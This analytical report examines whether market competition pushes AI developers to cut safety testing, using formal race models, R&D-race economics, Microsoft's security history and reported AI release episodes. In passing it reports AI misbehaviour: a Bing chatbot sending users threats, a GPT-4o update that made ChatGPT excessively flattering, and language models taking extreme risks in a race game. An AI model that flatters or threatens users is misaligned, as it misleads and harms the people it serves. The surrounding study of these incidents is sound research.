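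Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer with sales like these has to keep releasing models even if it expects to always share the market, because its customers soon want something newer.

Recent price cuts also leave it unclear whether AI companies expect a winner-take-all market. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models to a fifth of its previous level in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. They could have been trying to attract users before one company dominates the market. They could also have been responding to cheap open-weight models, which handled 13% of the text on the developer platform Vercel in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly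 two-thirds of the spending there, so its customers were not leaving quickly.

A more informative test is whether a company's conduct changes when its leaders' views do. Anthropic first spoke publicly of an unassailable lead and later of products that may become more alike, while its commitments to buy computing power kept growing. Its leaders' private views may not have changed. Even if they did, Anthropic must pay for most of that computing power whether or not it uses it, so it would still need new models to sell. Contracts signed while its leaders expected a single winner could keep the company racing for years after they stopped expecting one.

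On testing itself, the only evidence is what companies say. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't take the same precautions. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also made clear that it won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does. Neither statement shows that the company has cut a test short because it feared losing the market. To find out, an outsider would need to compare the tests Anthropic had planned before a rival's launch with the ones it ran afterwards.

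## How much safety a winner-take-most contest costs

Researchers use formal models to study how much safety AI companies would give up to win, which the companies' statements and spending don't show. They assume a contest with a large prize and work out how far each competitor would cut its precautions. The answer depends on how sharply a small lead raises the chance of winning, who suffers from an accident, and whether competitors can see each other's progress.

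### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish their AI.

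A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's ability is drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and μ. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so ability matters more than risk-taking if μ is large.

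Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(e·n),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five teams choose 20%.

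Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
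| Twice the weight on skill (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A disaster is more likely here when there are more teams, and less likely when teams are less hostile or skill matters more. But if each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a great deal (μ = 5, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

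More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. If everybody knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team. Suppose the leader has an ability of 0.9, the second team has 0.8, and e = 1. The second team could score 0.8 by dropping all its precautions, so the leader risks losing if its safety level is above 0.1. A leader that didn't know its rival was so close would have been more careful. Learning that the rival is far behind makes a leader more careful, but on average that doesn't make up for the safety lost in close races.

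### A contest between two firms

In *Racing to the Precipice* the best score always wins, whereas a real developer can be slightly ahead and still lose. A simple contest can allow for this. Two equal firms each have one unit of effort to divide. One firm puts x into speed and 1 − x into safety, and its rival's speed is y. The firm's chance of winning is

x^r/(x^r + y^r).

If the firm wins, its prize survives with probability 1 − x, and otherwise an accident destroys it. The loser gets nothing.

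The number r measures how decisive the contest is. A firm that puts twice as much effort into speed as its rival wins 59% of the time if r = 0.5, 67% if r = 1 and 94% if r = 4. The case r = 1 is convenient for comparison because the chance of winning is proportional to effort.

The firm's expected gain is its chance of winning times 1 − x times the prize. A small increase in x raises the chance of winning at a proportional rate of r/x times the chance of losing. It lowers the chance that the prize survives at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − x). The firm does best where the two rates are equal. Equal firms choose the same speed, so each loses half the time and

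r/(2x) = 1/(1 − x).

This gives x = r/(2 + r), and the safety level is

1 − x = 2/(2 + r).

Safety falls from 80% at r = 0.5 to 67% at r = 1 and 33% at r = 4. These percentages are shares of an invented unit of effort, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful. Neither firm gains from the cuts, because each still wins half the time. At r = 4 each firm can expect a sixth of the prize, but could expect nearly half if they could agree to go slowly.

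The size of the prize has dropped out of the formula. If the prize grows from £1 billion to £100 billion, a firm has a hundred times as much to gain by winning but also a hundred times as much to lose in an accident. The difference between winning and losing does matter. Suppose that both firms end up with customers, and that an accident destroys the revenue of the firm that causes it. If g is the winner's share of the market minus the loser's, the same steps give

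safety = 2/(2 + r·g).

At r = 1, safety is 67% if the winner takes everything, 71% if the market splits 90:10 and 80% if it splits 75:25. This difference is the main reason to ask whether developers compete for the market or in it. In a market that tips, g is close to 1, and even a moderately decisive contest reduces safety considerably. If rivals end up with similar shares, g is close to zero and speed gains them little.

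A bigger prize does lower safety if an accident would also destroy a firm's existing business. At r = 1 in a winner-take-all contest, safety is 86% if that business is worth as much as the prize, but 71% if the prize is worth ten times as much as the business. A start-up with no other business therefore has more reason to accept risk than a large company with one.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds the same pattern in a more detailed model. Three labs divide their computing power between research, safety and customers while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5, the labs spend half their computing power on research,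 and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Making the contest half as decisive cuts the risk to 49%, and so does halving the prize's share of what the labs stand to lose. Making the contest twice as decisive raises the risk to 81%.

### Changing the assumptions

The simple contest leaves out much that could matter. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with r = 1 and the loser getting no share of the market throughout.

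| Assumption | Safety |
|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 67% |
| Three firms | 60% |
| Ten firms | 53% |
| One firm gets ten times as much from each unit of speed | 83% for the leader, 56% for the laggard |
| The winner's accident also costs the loser half the prize | 60% |
| The accident costs both firms that extra amount | 75% |
| Customers care as much about safety as about speed | 75% |
| The winner can remove half of the remaining risk afterwards | 33% during the contest, 67% after the repair |

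With n equal firms and a contest of decisiveness r, safety is n/(n + r(n − 1)). Each extra rival lowers safety by less than the one before, and at r = 1 safety never falls below 50%. With only two firms, doubling r from 1 to 2 lowers safety to 50%, as much as adding an unlimited number of competitors would at r = 1.

In recent models, more firms usually mean more risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Those figures assume that research at a given speed is equally dangerous however many labs share it. If each additional lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in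 the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

A wide gap between two firms makes the contest safer overall, raising the winner's average safety from 67% to 77%. The leader can take more precautions because it will probably win anyway. The laggard, however, cuts its safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise and nothing to lose if it fails. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human players choose between safe and unsafe development in a race, and found that those who fell behind took more risks.

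A laggard may instead hold back if losing would be tolerable. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, finds that a laggard doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A company in the same position might keep a small, profitable business rather than risk it on a rushed launch.

Firms choose more safety if it helps them win. The 75% figure comes from multiplying each firm's weight in the contest by its safety level, so a careless firm loses customers as well as risking an accident. Safety helps a firm win in this way only if customers can tell which firm is careful, a question covered in the section on safety when rivals coexist.

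A winner that no longer has to worry about a rival might spend some of its profits on making its product safe. In the simple contest, the firms' anticipation of this repair can cancel its benefit. If they know that the winner will be able to remove half of the remaining risk, they double their speed during the contest, and the final risk is the same as it would be without repair. Repair helps only if it comes before the accident and is so effective that the firms have no precautions left to cut, which at r = 1 means removing more than two-thirds of the risk.

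Gan finds a weaker version of this effect. If safety research becomes more productive, the labs race faster, which cancels about 26% to 34% of the gain. If every lab has to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. So a safety requirement that doesn't limit speed can still help, but less than it would if the labs didn't react to it.

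### When an accident harms everyone

An accident at one AI company could hurt the others, for example by leading a government to shut down the whole industry. The table shows that whether this risk makes companies more careful depends on who bears the harm. If the winner's accident does the loser harm equal to half the prize and does the winner no extra harm, safety falls from 67% to 60%, because losing is now worse and a firm can avoid being the victim of its rival's accident by winning. If the winner has to bear the same extra harm, safety rises to 75%.

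Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that, above a certain number of competitors, fear of a rival's accident keeps firms racing even though each expects reaching advanced AI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. She and her colleagues think this could explain why company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about.

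In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy. Suppose two developers are ready to deploy systems with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of D for each of them. A developer certain that its rival will deploy at once faces an expected loss of 0.2 × D whether it goes first or not, so its choice depends only on the prize for going first. But as D grows, developers deploy in more situations where they expect to be worse off for it.

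The argument holds only if the rival would deploy anyway and be just as dangerous. If a developer can lower the risk by winning and being careful, or if its rival would wait when it waits, D matters again. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

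Two other papers dispute that racing is always in a competitor's self-interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is small, a country has little to gain from taking the risk.

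Tan suggests two remedies that fit the simple contest well. Making a developer liable for the whole harm to both sides, which is 2D with two developers, would raise the cost of causing an accident. Requiring the winner to share its prize would reduce g. A company can't pay damages after a catastrophe, so liability would have to deter the company beforehand.

### Whether it helps to see a rival's progress

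Public knowledge of every competitor's ability is more dangerous than private knowledge of one's own only when the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find this in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, which adds decisiveness, or how much a lead improves the chance of winning, to the *Racing to the Precipice* model, so the best score no longer wins for certain. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, as in the simple contest. Competitors who can see each other's ability relax if they are far apart and cut safety sharply if they are close. When decisiveness is low, a small lead is worth little, so close rivals have less reason to cut safety. The relaxing effect is then the stronger one, which makes public knowledge safer.

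Competitors in these models choose their safety once and can't react to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, instead study two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may rationally continue forever, which makes a disaster certain in the model.

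Detecting a rival's actions faster doesn't always help. If each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, quick detection can tempt it to wait for the rival to stop first. And if the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster however well they can observe each other.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and restart while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is, in which the leader waits for safety to catch up. At risks in between, either can happen. They also find that restraint is harder to maintain when firms hide their best models for longer before release, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

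A developer might therefore be safer not knowing that a rival is close if it has to make one irreversible decision, but safer knowing if it can slow down and see whether the rival does the same. Publishing research findings has a different effect from publishing news about progress. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would spend 69 months on a stretch of development that would take 18 in a race. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave things out, and also reach foreign rivals.

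### What one firm's restraint achieves

A firm that slows down alone can make its rival more careful, because the rival then needs less speed to have a good chance of winning. In the simple contest with r = 1, if one firm publicly commits to a safety level of 90%, its rival's best safety level rises from 67% to 77%. But the firm that committed wins only 30% of the time, and its expected gain falls from 33% of the prize to 27%.

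A small commitment can benefit the firm that makes it. If the firm commits to 72%, its rival rises to 68%, and the firm's expected gain increases slightly, to 33.7% of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from a credible promise to go more slowly. The promise has to be hard to break, because the firm would gain even more by speeding up once its rival believed the promise.

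Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. But if the prize is small compared with the labs' other business, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

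### What the models cannot establish

Nobody has measured decisiveness, r, for AI developers. Gan chose the value at which racing labs would use half their computing power for research, rather than estimating it from data. The 75% chance of catastrophe is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. On Gan's averaged measure, competition for the prize explains 65% of the extra risk from racing if the starting chance of catastrophe is 75%, but only 44% if it is 25%.

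The formula for the chance of winning matters as much as the numbers in it. The simple contest uses the ratio of the two speeds, so a firm with any speed is certain to beat a firm with none, and both firms always give up some safety. Gan's and Emery-Xu's models use the difference between the speeds instead. If the firm's chance of winning is e^(kx)/(e^(kx) + e^(ky)), where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718), the safety level is 2/k when k is above 2 and 100% otherwise. At k = 2, a firm that put everything into speed would beat a completely safe rival 88% of the time, yet neither firm would cut any safety. Both formulas are standard in economics, and there is no evidence about which describes AI better.

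The contest models are also built on the assumption that safety and speed compete for the same effort. A two-month test that delays a launch fits this assumption, but some safety work, such as making an AI model follow instructions reliably, also makes the product more useful. Competition could lead a lab to spend more on that work, which would be counted as speed in the simple contest model.

Experiments can show how people respond to a race, but not whether laboratories are in one, because the experimenters set the incentives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a race in which unsafe development always earned more per round than safe development. It earned 2.4 points instead of 1.0 if the rival was safe, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival was unsafe. The only drawback was a risk that built up with each unsafe choice. The models followed more extreme policies than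 human players did, which may matter if companies ever let AI systems make such decisions.

A single value of r may not suit a developer competing in two contests at once. r·g seems fairly low for sales through OpenRouter, where former leaders kept many of their customers, but a contest to automate AI research could be much more decisive.

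## When the pressure on safety is greatest

In most of the contest models in the last section, a firm chooses its level of safety once. A real developer chooses again with every release. If it spends a month on testing, it would lose a few weeks' sales at some times but could lose the whole market at others.

### A small gain at the right time

In the two-product model from the section on tipping, a firm's lead over an even split grows by half each period if a/t is 1.5. Two extra points of market share then matter a great deal to a firm at 49% but hardly at all to one at 70%.

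| Period | Starting at 49% | Starting at 51% | Starting at 70% | Starting at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 51.5% | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 52.3% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 46.6% | 53.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 57.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The firm at 70% gets a few more users for two periods, after which it has every user either way, while the firm at 49% goes from losing the market to winning it.

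Suppose that the market is worth £2 billion to the winner. By skipping a test, a developer can release its model earlier and gain two percentage points of market share, but accidents and lawsuits will cost it £300 million on average. If it thinks its share is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, the two points raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. That is worth £400 million, so it skips the test. If its share is somewhere between 65% and 75%, the two points don't change its chance of winning, so it has no reason to skip the test. The two points don't help a developer at 30% either, though it may gamble on something bigger.

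The pre-tipping window is longer when a delay loses a firm more market share. A firm that starts at 51% would lose the market if a delay reduced its share by two points at the start or one period later. After that, its lead is large enough to survive a two-point loss. A five-point loss could reverse the result in any of the first four periods, so the window is about twice as long for a long test as for a short one.

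If a/t is below 1, there is no such window. A two-point gain shrinks every period and the market ends up evenly split, so no release is worth much more than any other. But a developer that wrongly expects the market to tip will still feel the pressure.

### Level rivals and clear leaders

Economists have a separate theory of races with several stages, won by the first firm to finish them all. Suppose two firms race to complete three stages, and each coin toss decides which firm completes its next one. If each firm has completed one stage, the next toss moves a firm's chance of winning the race to 75% or 25%. If one firm leads by two stages to none, the next toss moves its chance to 100% or 75%. The toss matters half as much in the second case, so both firms have less reason to spend heavily on it. It matters most when each firm has completed two stages, because it then decides the race.

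In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race in which firms choose how hard to try. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. The leader tries harder partly because pulling further ahead lets it avoid the part of the race that takes the most effort, when the two are level, whereas a follower that catches up has to go through it. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower draws level.

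Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, explains that in models where research involves no chance, the slightest advantage for one firm makes the other drop out immediately. The firms compete intensely for a short time at the start, and the winner then finishes the project almost undisturbed.

These models describe research effort and relate to safety only indirectly. If a firm has to divide the same staff and time between speed and safety, it is most likely to cut its precautions when its research effort peaks.

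The pattern can fail if the follower has a way to overtake the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that a follower competes vigorously when it has a chance to jump ahead, and should drop out only if the leader can be sure of staying in front until the end. The pattern can also fail if past research continues to make a discovery more likely. In Doraszelski's own model, firms build up knowledge that has this effect, so a firm with a large stock of it can ease off. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, and total spending isn't necessarily highest when the two are level. His example is the race to read the human genome. When the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project brought its target forward from 2005 to 2003. Celera had started far behind, but it finished a draft first, in 2000.

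Experiments give mixed results. In Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), pairs of players chose no effort, low effort or high effort in each round until one reached a target. In theory, both should choose high effort when level, but a follower two or more points behind should give up and let the leader continue at low effort. The players did try hardest when they were level, and leaders tried harder than followers. But Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), an earlier test of the Harris and Vickers model, found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap didn't turn the race into a monopoly.

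AI developers are probably closer to the exceptions. Those that are behind have often caught up quickly, so a clear lead may ease the pressure on safety much less than Harris and Vickers would predict.

### "Ship it on Tuesday"

Software security is the best-documented case of firms putting off protection while they compete for a market. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that they do so for mostly economic reasons. Network effects, high fixed costs and switching costs tend to give software markets a dominant firm, which makes entering quickly extremely important. Anderson therefore called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational, though cynics blamed Bill Gates personally for it.

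Anderson also argued that a company that wants its platform to win has to attract the developers who write programs for it, and compulsory security makes their work harder. He thought this explained why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT, the version for businesses, could restrict what each program did, but most programs ran with an administrator's powers, which made the restrictions largely irrelevant. Platform owners also arranged for users to bear most of the support costs, since developers might otherwise choose another platform.

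If Anderson was right, better training wouldn't have solved the problem. In a later paper with Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), he said programmers had better tools and training than ten years earlier and could write more secure software, but had little incentive to do so.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of compulsory security might be a rule that an agent must ask a person before it spends money or deletes a file. The rule makes accidents less likely but the agent more annoying to build products on. A developer that wants toolmakers to choose its platform may leave the rule out even if it has plenty of time for testing.

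### Microsoft's change of priorities

On 15 January 2002 Gates told all of Microsoft's employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. In the memo, reproduced in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he wrote that new features had made Microsoft's software more attractive but wouldn't matter unless customers trusted it. He told staff that from then on, if they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they should fix the problem.

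The memo led to real changes. About 7,000 programmers were to stop development in February 2002 for security training, according to a New York Times report cited in the USENIX conference slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. In April, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) thought the initiative might delay the next round of products. Microsoft began releasing security updates on a regular schedule in 2003 and later published its process for building security into new software.

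The timing fits poorly with the idea that a firm neglects safety during the contest and attends to it after winning, even though the order of events appears to match. IBM stopped courting developers for OS/2 in 1996, almost six years before the memo. Windows 98, released in between, still had the weaknesses that Anderson described, although Microsoft was then competing with Netscape over browsers. Customers had been complaining too. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes an analyst who was surprised that Microsoft was "only now 'hearing'" them.

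The immediate cause seems to have been a threat to sales. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's products. Michael Howard, who worked on security at the company, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that some customers then reconsidered using its web server software. Unlike Windows, that software had strong competitors, including the free Apache server. Gates also wanted businesses to adopt .NET, Microsoft's new platform for online services, and wrote that people wouldn't be willing or able to use it unless it was trustworthy. He also mentioned the attacks of 11 September, which had made everyone more aware of weak infrastructure. So Microsoft improved its security largely because it wanted to win customers for a new platform and could lose existing customers to competitors.

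The earlier neglect had causes besides the race for the market. According to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*, Microsoft told critics that its popularity made it an attractive target and that very tight security made software harder to use. Both claims are plausible. A worm that works on Windows reaches far more computers than one written for a niche system, so attacks would have grown with Microsoft's share even if the quality of its code had stayed the same. A flaw that mattered little on a standalone PC also became serious once the PC was online.

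Anderson also argued that software is insecure because buyers can't easily tell whether it is secure, so they won't pay extra for security, and because the company that could prevent an attack often doesn't bear its cost. He noted that bad security products drove out good ones even in fairly competitive markets. The race for the market therefore explains part of Microsoft's record, mainly the hurry and the wish to please developers, but a slower contest might also have produced insecure software.

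### AI releases under pressure

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google responded with a "code red" because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared for the future of search, according to Goldman (2025) in Fortune. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, with an advertisement that included a wrong answer about a space telescope. The error suggests haste, but it was hardly a safety failure.

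Microsoft's release is a better example of a safety problem. That same month, Microsoft put a chatbot based on an OpenAI model into Bing, and within days the chatbot had sent users threats and declarations of love. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited each conversation to five exchanges. A longer test with ordinary users would probably have found the problem, although nobody has shown that Microsoft cut a planned test short.

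The most direct evidence of shorter testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but has sometimes tested newer models for less than a week, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

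If the report is right, OpenAI gave up safety work, but the harm is harder to establish. Some of the shorter tests may have been for small updates to models that the company already understood, and automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks. Measuring the harm would require knowing which dangers a six-month test finds that a six-day test misses.

That same month, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The harm here is clear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had started rewarding the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also said that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because users who tried it liked it. More time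 wouldn't necessarily have helped, since OpenAI already had a warning and gave more weight to what users liked.

OpenAI made ChatGPT safer after reports of users having mental health crises. In October 2025 its managers declared a "code orange" because the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%, according to a New York Times report relayed in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. This is good evidence that competition put pressure on a safety measure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI reversed the measure.

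Altman declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 on 1 December. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. According to Sun (2025), The Verge had reported that OpenAI moved the launch forward from later in the month. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* adds that some employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red had set the date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, notes that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the code red. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have finished the model in November and still moved its launch forward by a week or two.

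There is no published evidence that this haste made GPT-5.2 less safe. OpenAI reported that the model generally matched or beat GPT-5.1 on tests of forbidden content. The largest improvements were on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had done worse. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and a hurried company might miss problems it doesn't test for.

The memo's effect on training may matter more than the launch date. Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism relays. An earlier attempt to do this had produced the flattering version of GPT-4o. An outsider who only counted days of testing would miss this trade-off, because a company can run every planned test on a model it has trained to please people too much.

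### Three paths of pressure

Pressure on safety could follow three paths over time. In a market that tips, it peaks while shares are close and then falls. Under serial displacement, it peaks with each generation of models, because each gives a developer the chance to take most of the market. Among rivals who coexist, it stays fairly steady, because a developer that releases late always loses some sales but never all of them.

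An invented example shows how the risks accumulate over several releases. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident if its developer runs none of its tests, 3% if the developer runs half of them, and 1% if the developer runs them all. The table gives the chance of at least one accident over ten releases.

| Path | Testing | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| One peak, then relief | None for the first two releases, full for the other eight | 17% |
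| A peak at every generation | None for any release | 40% |
| Steady, moderate pressure | Half for every release | 26% |
| Steady, light pressure | Full for every release | 10% |

A single early peak in pressure is safer than moderate pressure that never stops, provided the winner tests its later models. If it keeps skipping tests, its risk is 40%, the same as under serial displacement.

The second path need not be as bad if the quiet periods between launches are long enough for a developer to build tests and train staff for the next model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had previously declared code reds to focus staff on a single goal. The most capable model typically kept its lead for only about seven weeks. If each launch brings a month of intense pressure, that leaves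 about three weeks of relief.

### What a winner does with its relief

A firm that has won the market can be more careful, because customers have nowhere else to go while it tests. It also has a large business to lose in an accident. But a firm that no longer has to hurry may take the savings as profit. In the theory behind Kassab and Xie's experiment, once the follower gives up, the leader reduces its effort to save money, and nothing makes it spend the savings on precautions.

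The leader may also remain under pressure. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) compares two versions of a model in which firms innovate step by step. If firms gain nothing from past research, the leader works harder as its lead grows, to avoid future competition. If knowledge accumulates, the leader reduces its effort and the follower catches up.

Dominant companies have behaved as if they were under threat. Gates warned Microsoft about Netscape in 1995, when Windows was already far ahead of other operating systems, and Google had nearly 90% of American searches when it declared a code red over ChatGPT. Both companies had won one market and feared that another product would make that market less important. An AI developer that dominated chatbots might fear the next kind of AI system for the same reason.

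A developer can slow down before it has won. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 while competitors were close behind, as the next section describes.

Even if the winner wants to repair its product, it may be too late. Anderson describes a program with a million bugs, each appearing about once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with ten million hours of testing will find about 10,000, so there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson's own figures, 100,000 bugs and 10%, would require ten times as many hours.) The defender could do better by redesigning the program to remove whole classes of bugs, but that is much easier before millions of people depend on it.

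Microsoft's later security work helped. The security researcher James Forshaw, writing on Microsoft's anniversary page, thought exploitable bugs had become harder to find over 20 years, though there were more places to look for them.

Microsoft could repair Windows after the worms of 2001 because, although the worms were expensive, the company and its customers could still install a better version. "Get it right by version 3" works only if the harm from version 1 is tolerable, and some harm from AI may not be. If someone steals a dangerous model's weights during the window when pressure on safety is greatest, the developer can't recall the copies, however careful it becomes later.

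In the example above, the first two untested releases together have a 9.75% chance of causing an accident, about the same as the 9.6% chance for ten fully tested releases. So even a winner that made all its later models perfectly safe would do no better than a developer that had tested properly all along. If the accident is irreversible, the winner's later caution would not help the people already harmed.

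The harm from an early peak in pressure depends on how capable the models are at the time. If the market for chatbots had tipped in 2023, developers would have been under the most pressure when the main harm their models could do was give bad advice. In a contest to automate AI research, the pressure would peak when models were much more capable.

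## Safety when rivals coexist

A developer that shares its market with rivals can usually survive releasing a model late, but it still needs a reason to spend the extra time on testing. Whether it has one depends on how much more customers will pay for a safer model and how much an accident would cost it.

### How customers can reward care

Suppose a developer makes a profit of £1 billion a year from business customers. Extra testing would cost £10 million and cut the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 1%. If switching is easy and 40% of customers would leave after a failure, the testing saves £16 million on average (4% of £400 million), so it is worth doing. If switching is so hard that only 5% would leave, the testing saves £2 million, which is less than it costs. Easy switching makes both a late release and a failure more expensive.

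Business customers can also set conditions before anything goes wrong. A bank choosing among three similar models can refuse to sign until it has seen test results, but it has little leverage over a lone supplier. Once one developer agrees, the others may have to do the same.

Liability makes a developer pay for some of the harm its model does to other people, and insurance replaces occasional large bills with regular smaller ones. If an insurer charges £20 million a year to cover an untested model and £8 million to cover a tested one, a £10 million test pays for itself within a year even if nothing goes wrong. But this works only if the insurer can tell the two models apart, and the insurer can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its reserves.

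### Why the reward may be too small

Many of the people a model can harm aren't its developer's customers. If criminals use a model to write convincing scam messages to pensioners, the victims can't respond by cancelling a subscription, and honest customers have no reason to switch to a rival.

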